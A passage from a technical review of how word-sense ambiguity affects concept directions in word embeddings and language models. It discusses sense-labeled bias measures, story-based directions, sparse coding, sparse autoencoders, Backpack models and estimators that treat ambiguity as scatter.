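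The direct test would take little work, because SemCor already has human sense labels. For each ambiguous pair, one would compute the difference between the two words' average hidden states twice, first over sentences that use the intended sense and then over the same number of sentences drawn from all uses. The number should match because an average over fewer sentences is noisier. One should also compare both differences with a direction from unambiguous pairs, since removing an unintended sense that the ambiguous pairs share could make them agree less with each other.

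### Social bias, sense by sense

Sense vectors have also changed what researchers can measure. Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, compute a gender score for a sense s as

bias(s) = sim(v_man, v_s) − sim(v_woman, v_s),

where v_man and v_woman belong to the first noun senses of "man" and "woman" in WordNet, and sim is the similarity of two vectors. If that is the cosine and all vectors have length one, the score is the inner product of v_s with v_man − v_woman, a concept direction made from a single sense-labeled pair. In their example, two senses of "doctor", one of them the holder of a PhD, got different scores. A single vector for "doctor" would have given one.

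Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) tested this in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*. They compared two sets of sense vectors, LMMS (by Loureiro and Jorge) and ARES, with word vectors made by averaging each word's sense vectors. The table gives the bias scores for both kinds of vector, where a larger number means more bias.

| Sense tested | LMMS, word | LMMS, sense | ARES, word | ARES, sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
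| "black", race | 5.36 | 4.64 | 5.40 | 5.67 |
| "black", color | 5.36 | 1.64 | 5.40 | 4.83 |
| "Japanese" and others, nationality | 7.78 | 7.01 | 6.94 | 5.75 |
| "Japanese" and others, language | 7.78 | 8.23 | 6.94 | 7.38 |
| "nurse" and others, noun | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| "nurse" and others, verb | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

As expected, the six occupation words show stronger gender bias as nouns, which refer to a person, than as verbs. Each word's overall score lies between the two, so a word-level test understates the noun's bias. LMMS separates the racial sense of "black" from the color sense much better than ARES does.

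Other results are harder to explain. Languages scored as more biased than nationalities. In LMMS, the word "black" scored higher than either of the two senses. Its vector is an unweighted average of all its WordNet senses, including "angry", "hopeless" and "evil", which probably raised the score. An ordinary trained vector would give such rare senses less weight, so the gap between word and sense scores may be different in practice.

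Zhou and colleagues also report that sense vectors were more biased than word vectors in every category they used from WEAT, a standard association test. In two of these categories, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, the effect size for senses was 2.00 or 1.99. The maximum is 2, which requires all the words within each group to have the same score, but the scores of real flowers and insects should vary. These near-maximum values may arise because the test takes the highest similarity over all combinations of senses, so this result is weak evidence of hidden bias. On a test of gender associations, word vectors were more biased than sense vectors.

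The test of BERT itself used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Black people friendly and one calling them arrogant. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely, minus 50, so 0 is neutral. BERT-base scored 10.2 for "black" as a race and −6.6 for "black" as a color, as in sentences about dresses. The mean of the two is 1.8, so a test that ignored senses could have found BERT-base almost neutral. This is the clearest case of a word-level score hiding a difference between senses, but it doesn't generalize well, since BERT-large scored −17.6 for the race and −8.9 for the color. All the sentences about "black" came from four templates and ten adjectives, and small changes in wording might affect the scores as much as the sense does.

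### Directions from matched stories

Researchers can also compare whole texts instead of labeled words. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as admitting and hiding an error. They wrote a one- or two-sentence description of each pair, from which two language models generated stories in five languages and ten genres. Each story has a partner with the same characters and situation that expresses the opposite concept. Each side of a pair has 1,000 stories, and the full collection of about two million cost roughly $500.

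To get a direction, Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through a model, averaged the hidden states over all tokens after the first 50, and subtracted the average for the opposite concept. They used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The directions picked out relevant passages in real conversations and web pages, and steering with them changed the models' answers as intended.

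The description serves as a sense label because it explains in a sentence what the concept means, so nobody has to find that meaning in a dictionary. The concept's name matters little after that, and for the median pair, no story contains the name.

To see what happens to the ambiguity of a single word, let n⁺_w and n⁻_w be the word's share of the tokens on the two sides, and h⁺_w and h⁻_w its average hidden states there. The difference between the two overall averages is then exactly

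Σ_w [ n̄_w (h⁺_w − h⁻_w) + (n⁺_w − n⁻_w) h̄_w ],

where a bar means the average of the two sides. In the first term, each word is compared with itself, so f_w cancels. The second term depends on which words each side uses. A word pair has only the second term, because "king" occurs on one side and "queen" on the other, and each makes up 100% of its side. In a story of 300 words, a word that occurs once makes up a third of a percent. If "right" occurs equally often in both sets of stories, its other senses have almost no effect on the direction.

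But the two sides differ in vocabulary, and the second term adds up these differences. In the English stories about errors, "sorry" occurs in 39 of 200 stories on the admitting side and in none on the other. Scherbakov and colleagues tested how well word counts alone could tell the two sides apart, using the AUROC, the probability that a random story from one side scores higher than a random story from the other. The median over all pairs was 0.986, and it barely changed when they removed common words such as "the". Directions made from 128 stories per side reached medians of 0.985 to 0.997 on new stories. So a direction's nearly perfect classification of stories is no evidence that it represents more than vocabulary.

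The masking test addresses this more directly. For ten pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the 30 most distinctive words on each side with a vague noun such as "thing" or "place", then recomputed the direction in Qwen3-8B. For eight pairs, the cosine with the original direction was between 0.94 and 0.98. It was 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a pair about utilitarian arguments. When they replaced 60 other words instead, the cosine was 0.98 or higher.

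This rules out a direction that depends on a few telltale words, at least for most of the ten. The direction could still depend on vocabulary more broadly, since a story without "sorry" may still contain "regret" and "my fault". It would help to know how well word counts can separate the stories after masking. If they separate them almost perfectly, the high cosines are little evidence against this broader dependence. Some difference in vocabulary is unavoidable, though, because people who admit errors apologize.

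The directions also depend on how each generator portrays a concept. Vectors made from one generator's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors made from the other's. A single direction, running roughly from bad to good, accounts for 23% to 25% of the squared length of all 1,036 vectors. Many of the pairs contrast something admirable with something deplorable, and matching the characters and setting does not remove that contrast.

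Matching seems to remove much of the random variation. For independent samples of N stories per side, the cosine between two estimates of a direction should be about 1/(1 + r/N), where r measures the variation between stories relative to the difference we want to capture. When stories were drawn separately for each side, the cosine was 0.39 to 0.47 for N = 8 and 0.91 to 0.93 for N = 128, and both fit an r of about 11. When each story stayed with its partner, the cosine was about 0.99 for N = 250, which gives an r of about 3. Scherbakov and colleagues don't make this calculation, and other differences between the two tests may explain part of the difference in r.

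### The limits of sense labels

Stories suit concepts like honesty better than concepts like left⇒right or noun⇒plural, which depend mostly on the choice of word. Those concepts require labeled words, and good labeled sentences are scarce. Engler and colleagues found that one suitable example per sense was usually satisfactory, though more examples made the vectors more stable. The results with stories are a reason for some caution about using so few examples. Directions computed from eight stories per side classified new stories fairly well, with median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such directions had a cosine below 0.5 with each other, so a direction can classify fairly well and still be unstable.

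WordNet's own examples add errors. Engler and colleagues found examples that used a synonym in place of the word, examples with misspellings, and a sentence about docking a boat listed under "undock". Rare senses also gave poor results. Iacobacci and colleagues had the same problem with "orthodontist", which occurred only 70 times in their labeled text and got an inaccurate vector.

WordNet also divides meanings very finely. It has five different pairs of opposite senses for "wet" and "dry", and people often disagree about which of several close senses a sentence uses. Some wrong labels change the concept direction only slightly. If a fifth of the sentences labeled as directional "right" meant "correct", and "left" were mislabeled at the same rate, the averages would contain the unintended senses with a weight of 0.2. With perpendicular senses of equal length, as in the earlier example, the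 cosine between the resulting direction and the intended one would still be 0.97. Confusing two close senses of "wet" would matter even less.

The bigger drawback of fine senses is that they split the available sentences into smaller groups, which makes each group's average noisier. *Real Multi-Sense or Pseudo Multi-Sense* reports better results on analogies after merging senses that did not really differ. For the "-s" problem, the coarsest label, noun or verb, is enough.

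Labels are also limited to the senses in the inventory. Lucy and colleagues used a version of WordNet last updated in 2006 and warn that some of its synonyms and antonyms may be outdated. Sense labels also don't remove associations that are unrelated to a word having several senses. On the SensePOLAR scale from "innocent" to "guilty", "doctor" leaned strongly towards "guilty". Engler and colleagues suspect that people write more about guilty doctors than about innocent ones.

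Labels are of little use for unembedding vectors, because an ordinary model has only one unembedding vector for "right", whatever sentence the word appears in. One could take a direction from the context vectors of labeled texts and multiply it by Cov(γ), which reverses the formula Park and colleagues use for steering. If their theory holds, this gives the matching direction among the unembedding vectors. But the token would still be ambiguous, so even with a perfectly clean direction, steering towards the left would lower the logit of "right" in every text, including after "Yes, your answer is", where it means "correct".

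## Separating senses without labels

To avoid the limits of sense labels, researchers have also tried to find senses automatically from patterns in the text or in the vectors. Most of these methods aim to describe single words. A method can do that well and still not help with the difference between two paired words, because the small detail it drops from each word may be the concept that distinguishes them.

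### Discourse atoms

The Linearity Assertion is not enough to identify a word's senses, because one vector can be written as a weighted sum of others in infinitely many ways. Even someone who knew the weights could not recover the senses of "tie" from its vector alone. Arora and colleagues address this by building the vectors of different words from a shared set of component vectors. One sense of "tie" relates to clothing, as do "shoe" and "jacket", so a single vector for clothing should help to rebuild all three.

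They look for m vectors of length one, A₁ to A_m, which they call *atoms of discourse*, and for coefficients α that minimize

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_{w,j} A_j‖²,

where each word may have at most k coefficients other than zero. The general technique is called *sparse coding*. With k = 1 it would be ordinary clustering, with each word in one cluster. With a larger k, a word can belong to several clusters at once.

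For 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, Arora and colleagues chose k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms. When they ran the algorithm several times from random starting points, many atoms from one run closely matched atoms from another. Merging two sets and removing the duplicates again left about 2,000 atoms. Raising k mostly added atoms with coefficients too small to distinguish from noise. Most coefficients were positive, as the Linearity Assertion requires, although the objective allows negative ones.

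These are the five atoms for "tie":

| Topic | Nearest words |
|---|---|
| Clothing | "trousers", "blouse", "waistcoat" |
| Sports seasons | "season", "teams", "winning" |
| Match scores | "scoreline", "goalless", "equaliser" |
| Wiring | "wires", "cables", "wiring" |
| Opera | "operatic", "soprano", "mezzo" |

The algorithm often gets the last atom or two wrong, and Arora and colleagues count the opera atom as such a mistake. The "drawn match" sense also seems to be spread over two atoms.

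The test used 200 ambiguous words with 704 WordNet senses, each of which college students had described with eight related words. The algorithm received a word and 20 senses, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to that word from those taken from other words. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random picking would have given about 18% and 20%. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the algorithm.

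The atoms account for only part of this result, because the algorithm also compared each sense with the word's own vector. Arora and colleagues added this comparison because 2,000 atoms are far too few to represent all the senses in WordNet. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) report in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* that the atoms become repetitive beyond a few thousand, so a larger set would not solve this problem.

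### Subtracting atoms

An atom is roughly a topic that many words share, so it is coarser than a sense. The two words of a good pair appear in similar contexts, so their intended senses will often share an atom. If the spatial senses of "left" and "right" share an atom for positions, subtracting one word's atom from the other's gives zero.

The objective makes this likely. We can again write the two intended senses as c + u and c − u. If their cosine is 0.7, the shared part c makes up 85% of the squared length of each. One atom along c accounts for all of that in both words, while another atom for u would account for only the remaining 15%. With five atoms per word, u will often end up in the error term. In full, the difference between two words is

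v_a − v_b = Σ_j (α_{a,j} − α_{b,j}) A_j + (η_a − η_b),

where η is the part of each vector that its atoms leave out. Unless some atom represents the concept, the concept is in the second bracket, and anyone who keeps only the atoms throws it away.

Khodak and colleagues refine the atoms by searching, for each word and atom, for a small set of words that includes the word itself and whose vectors are all close to one another and to the atom. These sets are specific enough to separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. But "left" is probably among the closest neighbors of "right", so the two words' sets for the spatial sense would overlap heavily, and their averages would also nearly cancel when subtracted.

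Atoms seem better suited to removing the *unintended* senses. We could subtract the atom for correctness from "right" and the atom for leaving from "left", then take the difference between the results. This doesn't change the component along u as long as u is perpendicular to both atoms. In the earlier example, the difference between "right" and "left" had a cosine of 0.77 with u. If each atom has a cosine of 0.85 with the unintended sense it represents, removing both leaves 28% of each unintended sense's squared length and raises the cosine with u to 0.91. Someone still has to read each atom's nearest words and decide whether its sense is unintended, but that takes one judgment per atom instead of one label per sentence. No published study seems to have tried this on concept directions.

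Separating senses this way would probably not help with the "-s" problem, because "work" the noun and "work" the verb belong to much the same topics. For example, the nine nearest words to one of the atoms that Arora and colleagues print are eight plural nouns, including "conferences", "meetings" and "seminars", and the verb "organizes".

### Clustering the contexts

Another approach is to learn several vectors for each word from the training text. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2015) extends skip-gram to do this, usually with three vectors per word, each for a different cluster of contexts. At each word, the program averages the vectors of up to five words on either side, finds the cluster nearest that average, and trains only that cluster's vector. A variant starts a new cluster whenever a context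 is too far from all the existing ones, so the number of vectors can differ from word to word.

The vectors often seem to match real senses of a word. For example, one vector for "rock" is close to "basalt" and "boulders", and another is close to "indie" and "progressive". Neelakantan and colleagues also tested the vectors against people's ratings of how similar two words are in meaning, using about 2,000 pairs of words in sentences. The table gives the rank correlation with those ratings, multiplied by 100, for 300-dimensional vectors.

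| Vectors compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram, one vector per word | 65.2 |
| Three per word, using only the one that best fits the sentence | 57.3 |
| Three per word, averaging the similarities of all combinations | 67.2 |
| The same average, weighted by how well each vector fits the sentence | 69.3 |

The score of 69.3 was a record, up from 65.7 for the best earlier method with several vectors per word. But subtracting one sense of "left" from one sense of "right" requires choosing a single vector for each word, and the version that does this did worse than ordinary skip-gram. About half of the improvement over skip-gram also appeared without using the sentence.

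The new vectors had 64% accuracy on analogy questions, compared with 67% for skip-gram and 12% for the earlier method. Neelakantan and colleagues consider the test unsuitable because an analogy question has no context for choosing a sense. Still, the result is no evidence that clustering makes difference vectors cleaner.

Clustering can add contamination, since it may split one sense by topic. Two of the three vectors for "plant" are botanical, one close to "tubers" and "soil" and the other to the names of plant families. If the algorithm split the spatial senses of "left" and "right" in the same way, we might take a vector for "left" from texts about traffic and one for "right" from texts about football. Their difference would then include the difference between traffic and football. Ordinary vectors have less of this problem, because each averages over all the topics its word appears in.

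With three vectors per word, each pair has nine possible differences. A program could choose the difference from each pair that agrees best with those chosen from the other pairs. This might work if each word in the list has a different unintended sense. But for a list of pairs like ("work", "works"), the verb differences would agree no better than the noun differences, so the program could easily choose the plural direction.

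### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply much the same idea as atoms to hidden states. They approximate a hidden state x as

x ≈ x₀ + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where d_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and f_i(x), which is never negative, is the feature's strength for this occurrence of the word. Training penalizes the error and also the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Because every occurrence has its own hidden state, "right" can activate one feature in directions for a driver and another in an argument.

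Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether features in GPT-2 Small change with a word's sense. They used 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word, which has the same sense in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half. They checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both contexts when the sense was the same, and different when the senses differed.

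Accuracy rose with the number of features and leveled off at about 49,000, or 64 times the number of dimensions. Two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK, are meant to reconstruct hidden states more accurately with fewer active features. Both had lower F₁ scores than the basic design in this test, so an autoencoder that reconstructs hidden states more efficiently does not necessarily separate senses better. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text from the same dataset as the test, which may have made the task easier.

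They also conclude that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish senses, but the evidence is weaker. It relies on *specificity*, the share of different-sense pairs in which the top feature differs. As they point out, an autoencoder that activates features at random gets the highest possible specificity, because its top feature changes almost every time. Attention outputs had higher specificity than other parts of the model but a lower F₁ score. We would expect the same pattern if the top features for attention outputs changed from one sentence to the next regardless of sense.

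For some words, the top features match the senses. Minegishi and colleagues interpreted each feature by looking at which tokens' logits it raises. In a sentence about astronauts, the top feature for "space" raised "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while in a sentence about a gap between teeth, the top feature raised "occupied" and "vacated". But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature most raised "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". That feature evidently represents the token, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

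For a word pair, the difference between two hidden states becomes

h(a) − h(b) ≈ Σ_i [f_i(a) − f_i(b)] d_i.

When an autoencoder splits the difference between two words into features, those that both words activate equally cancel out, and a researcher can inspect the rest. If a feature for correctness contributes a lot to "right" minus "left", the researcher can leave it out of the sum. Inspecting the features could also expose contamination that repeats in every pair. On a list of words like "works", which can be plural nouns or third-person verbs, the differences agree perfectly, but features for both senses would appear, provided that the autoencoder has learned them separately.

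Some contamination would survive this, because leaving out a feature that blends two senses also removes part of the intended sense. Ait Hou and Hwa found such blending in a sizable share of features. The approximation also omits the reconstruction error, which may contain part of the concept. Leaving out too many features is just as risky. If the autoencoder has one feature for "king" and another for "queen", and nothing else represents their gender, removing word-specific features also removes the gender.

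### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model that has several vectors per word from the start. Each token in a Backpack has 16 fixed vectors. A transformer processes the text, but its only job is to choose weights for these vectors, none of them negative. The context vector at position i is

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_{ℓij} C(x_j)_ℓ,

where C(x_j)_ℓ is vector number ℓ of the token x_j, and the sums run over all the tokens so far and all 16 vectors of each. The logits are linear in o_i, so each vector raises and lowers the logits of the same tokens in every text. The context changes only how strongly it does so.

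A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted held-out web text about as well as a transformer with 124 million (perplexities of 20.1 and 20.2). Most of the extra parameters produce the fixed vectors. In shorter training runs with a smaller model, using 16 vectors per token instead of one lowered perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

Hewitt and colleagues call the 16 vectors "sense vectors", but they say that these don't correspond to word senses. The vectors divide a word by its roles in prediction. For most words, vector 12 predicts related words, and vector 3 predicts the next token. The top tokens for vector 3 of "interest" include both "rate" and "groups", although interest rates and interest groups involve different senses of the word.

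Vectors with the same number have similar roles for many words, so subtracting vector 12 of "left" from vector 12 of "right" would at least compare vectors with similar roles. Clustering contexts doesn't provide this correspondence, since one word's second cluster has no connection with another's. But vector 12 of "right" may well predict both "left" and "correct", so the difference could still contain the unintended sense.

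Hewitt and colleagues noticed that vector 10 of many occupation words, such as "nurse" and "CEO", predicts the stereotypical pronoun, so they did not need to subtract anything to find gender stereotypes. They measured the bias with prompts like "My CEO said that", dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by the probability of the other, so a ratio of 1 is neutral.

| Model and change | Average ratio |
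|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 7.02 |
| Transformer, "he" minus "she" direction removed from the occupation's vector | 6.72 |
| Backpack, unchanged | 4.34 |
| Backpack, vector 10 of the occupation set to zero | 2.88 |
| Backpack, vector 10 reduced by the best amount for each occupation | 2.16 |

This result does not mean that the direction from "she" to "he" was contaminated. In the transformer, the occupation's vector passes through many nonlinear layers, which could recover the stereotype from other parts of it, while vector 10 of a Backpack acts on the logits directly. The setting was also narrow, with one occupation per prompt. Hewitt and colleagues don't know whether Backpacks would perform as well as transformers at larger sizes, and a researcher who wants to study an existing model would have to train a new Backpack instead.

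### Dropping ambiguous pairs

A simpler remedy is to keep the vectors as they are and remove ambiguous words from the list. BATS does this for its grammatical relations, using the parts of speech in WordNet. Nava and Wyart did something similar for their family trees, so that each word would have one place in WordNet. Any such filter misses the senses it doesn't cover. Nava and Wyart's filter covered only nouns and only ambiguity within their set of candidates, and their example tree of organisms still includes "fish", which is also a verb, and "plant", which can also mean a factory.

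Dropping pairs also makes the mean noisier, because it averages fewer differences. Suppose a list has 10 clean pairs and 20 ambiguous ones. Every difference has a wanted part of length one and an unrelated error of the same length, and each ambiguous pair also has an unintended part with a squared length of 0.5. The mean of the 10 clean pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the concept direction. For all 30 pairs, the cosine is 0.98 if the unintended parts are unrelated to one another and 0.89 if they are all the same. So it makes sense to drop pairs like ("work", "works") from a list of verbs, where the contamination repeats, but a long list of adjectives might give a better direction if it keeps a few ambiguous pairs whose unintended parts are unrelated.

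Filtering also assumes that enough unambiguous words exist, and there are very few for left and right.

One could also give ambiguous pairs less weight instead of dropping them. The weight could depend on how often a pair's words have their intended senses, but estimating this is usually done with labeled text. Weighting each pair by how well it agrees with the others requires no labels, but favors the wrong pairs if most of the list consists of ambiguous words like "work".

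### Estimates that treat ambiguity as scatter

Some estimators rely on the assumption that the concept is the only thing all the pairs have in common. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) fits a small set of perpendicular vectors to the words of a category or to the differences between paired words in a relation. The first vector represents what is most general, and all the words or differences have a positive component along it. The later vectors represent what is specific to individual words or pairs. Keeping only the first vector would therefore remove a stray sense of a single word, but it would retain an unintended sense that all the pairs share.

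Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the pair ("king", "queen") is ambiguous. It could stand for male⇒female, a change from words with "k" to words with "q", or a step down in a deck of cards. A concept like truthfulness has no pair of single tokens. They replace word pairs with pairs of contrasting prompts, subtract the hidden states within each pair, scale each difference to length one, and add up the scaled differences.

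This sum gives the most likely concept direction if the scaled differences follow a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*,

f(x) ∝ exp(κ μ·x),

which scatters unit vectors evenly around a mean direction μ, more tightly if κ is larger. The method thus assumes that everything unintended scatters evenly around the concept. If every pair combines a third-person verb with a plural noun, μ is the mixture of the two.

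Scaling each difference to length one limits the influence of unusually long ones. This could help with a few stray "-s" pairs in a list of verbs, since Vylomova and colleagues found that ambiguity made such differences longer. But ambiguity can also shorten a difference. In the "right" and "left" example, the difference has a length of 1.43, but it would be 2 if both words always had their intended senses. Scaling would give that pair more influence than it has in an ordinary mean.

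In Nguyen and Leng's own tests on truthfulness and utility, their direction was very similar to the ordinary mean difference, especially from the middle layers on. They compared it mainly with the first principal component. When used to steer LLaMA-2, their direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" as intended, while the principal component lowered them. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so reversing it might have been enough to fix this. A reversed sign can't explain the result for French⇒Spanish, though, where the principal component steered the model towards capital letters.

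The steering experiment used the word pairs from Park and colleagues, with only a space after each word, so there was no context to indicate which sense was meant. The experiment therefore did not test prompts written to make the intended concept clear, which are the part of the proposal most likely to reduce ambiguity.

### Fitting one vector to many words

In their later work on categories, Park and colleagues do without pairs altogether. They look for a vector ℓ for a category such as "animal", and predict that every word for an animal has the same projection on it:

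ℓ·g(y) / ‖ℓ‖² = 1 for every animal word y,

where g(y) is the token's unembedding vector after rescaling with the covariance matrix.

Ambiguous words should disturb this pattern, since the vector for "crane" also represents a machine. An estimator can use this by finding a direction along which the animal words have a large average projection but vary little. If the components of the word vectors vary independently, each component gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. If only some of the words have a particular sense, that sense varies a lot across the words and gets little weight.

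For example, many words for animals also refer to food. Suppose the animal component has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05 across the words on a list. If half of the words also have a food component of 1 and the rest have none, the food component has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The weights are 20 for "animal" and 2 for "food", and the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.995 with the animal direction, compared with 0.89 for a plain average of the words.

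Now suppose the list consists of words like "chicken", "lamb", "duck" and "salmon", which all have a food component of about 0.5, with a variance of only 0.01. The plain average is the same as before, but the weight for "food" is now 50, and the cosine with the animal direction falls to 0.37. If an unintended sense is equally strong in every word, this kind of estimator can do much worse than a plain average. Adding "wolf" and "spider" to the list would help, because the food component would then vary. The approach also needs a long list of words, so it suits "animal" much better than "left".

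Category directions can be perpendicular even when the words in a category have nothing in common, as the example of "spoon", "Tuesday" and "gravel" showed. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports perpendicular directions for five lists of random words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and also for joy and sadness. The post describes the second result as a failure because opposites should point in opposite directions. This is doubtful, since opposites usually occur in similar contexts and their vectors have much in common.

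Testing the vector on new words would be more informative. Animals that were not on the list should have large projections onto a vector for animals, whereas we can't say which other words belong with "toaster" and "penguin". Even this test would miss the food sense if the new animals were "turkey" and "trout", which are also foods.
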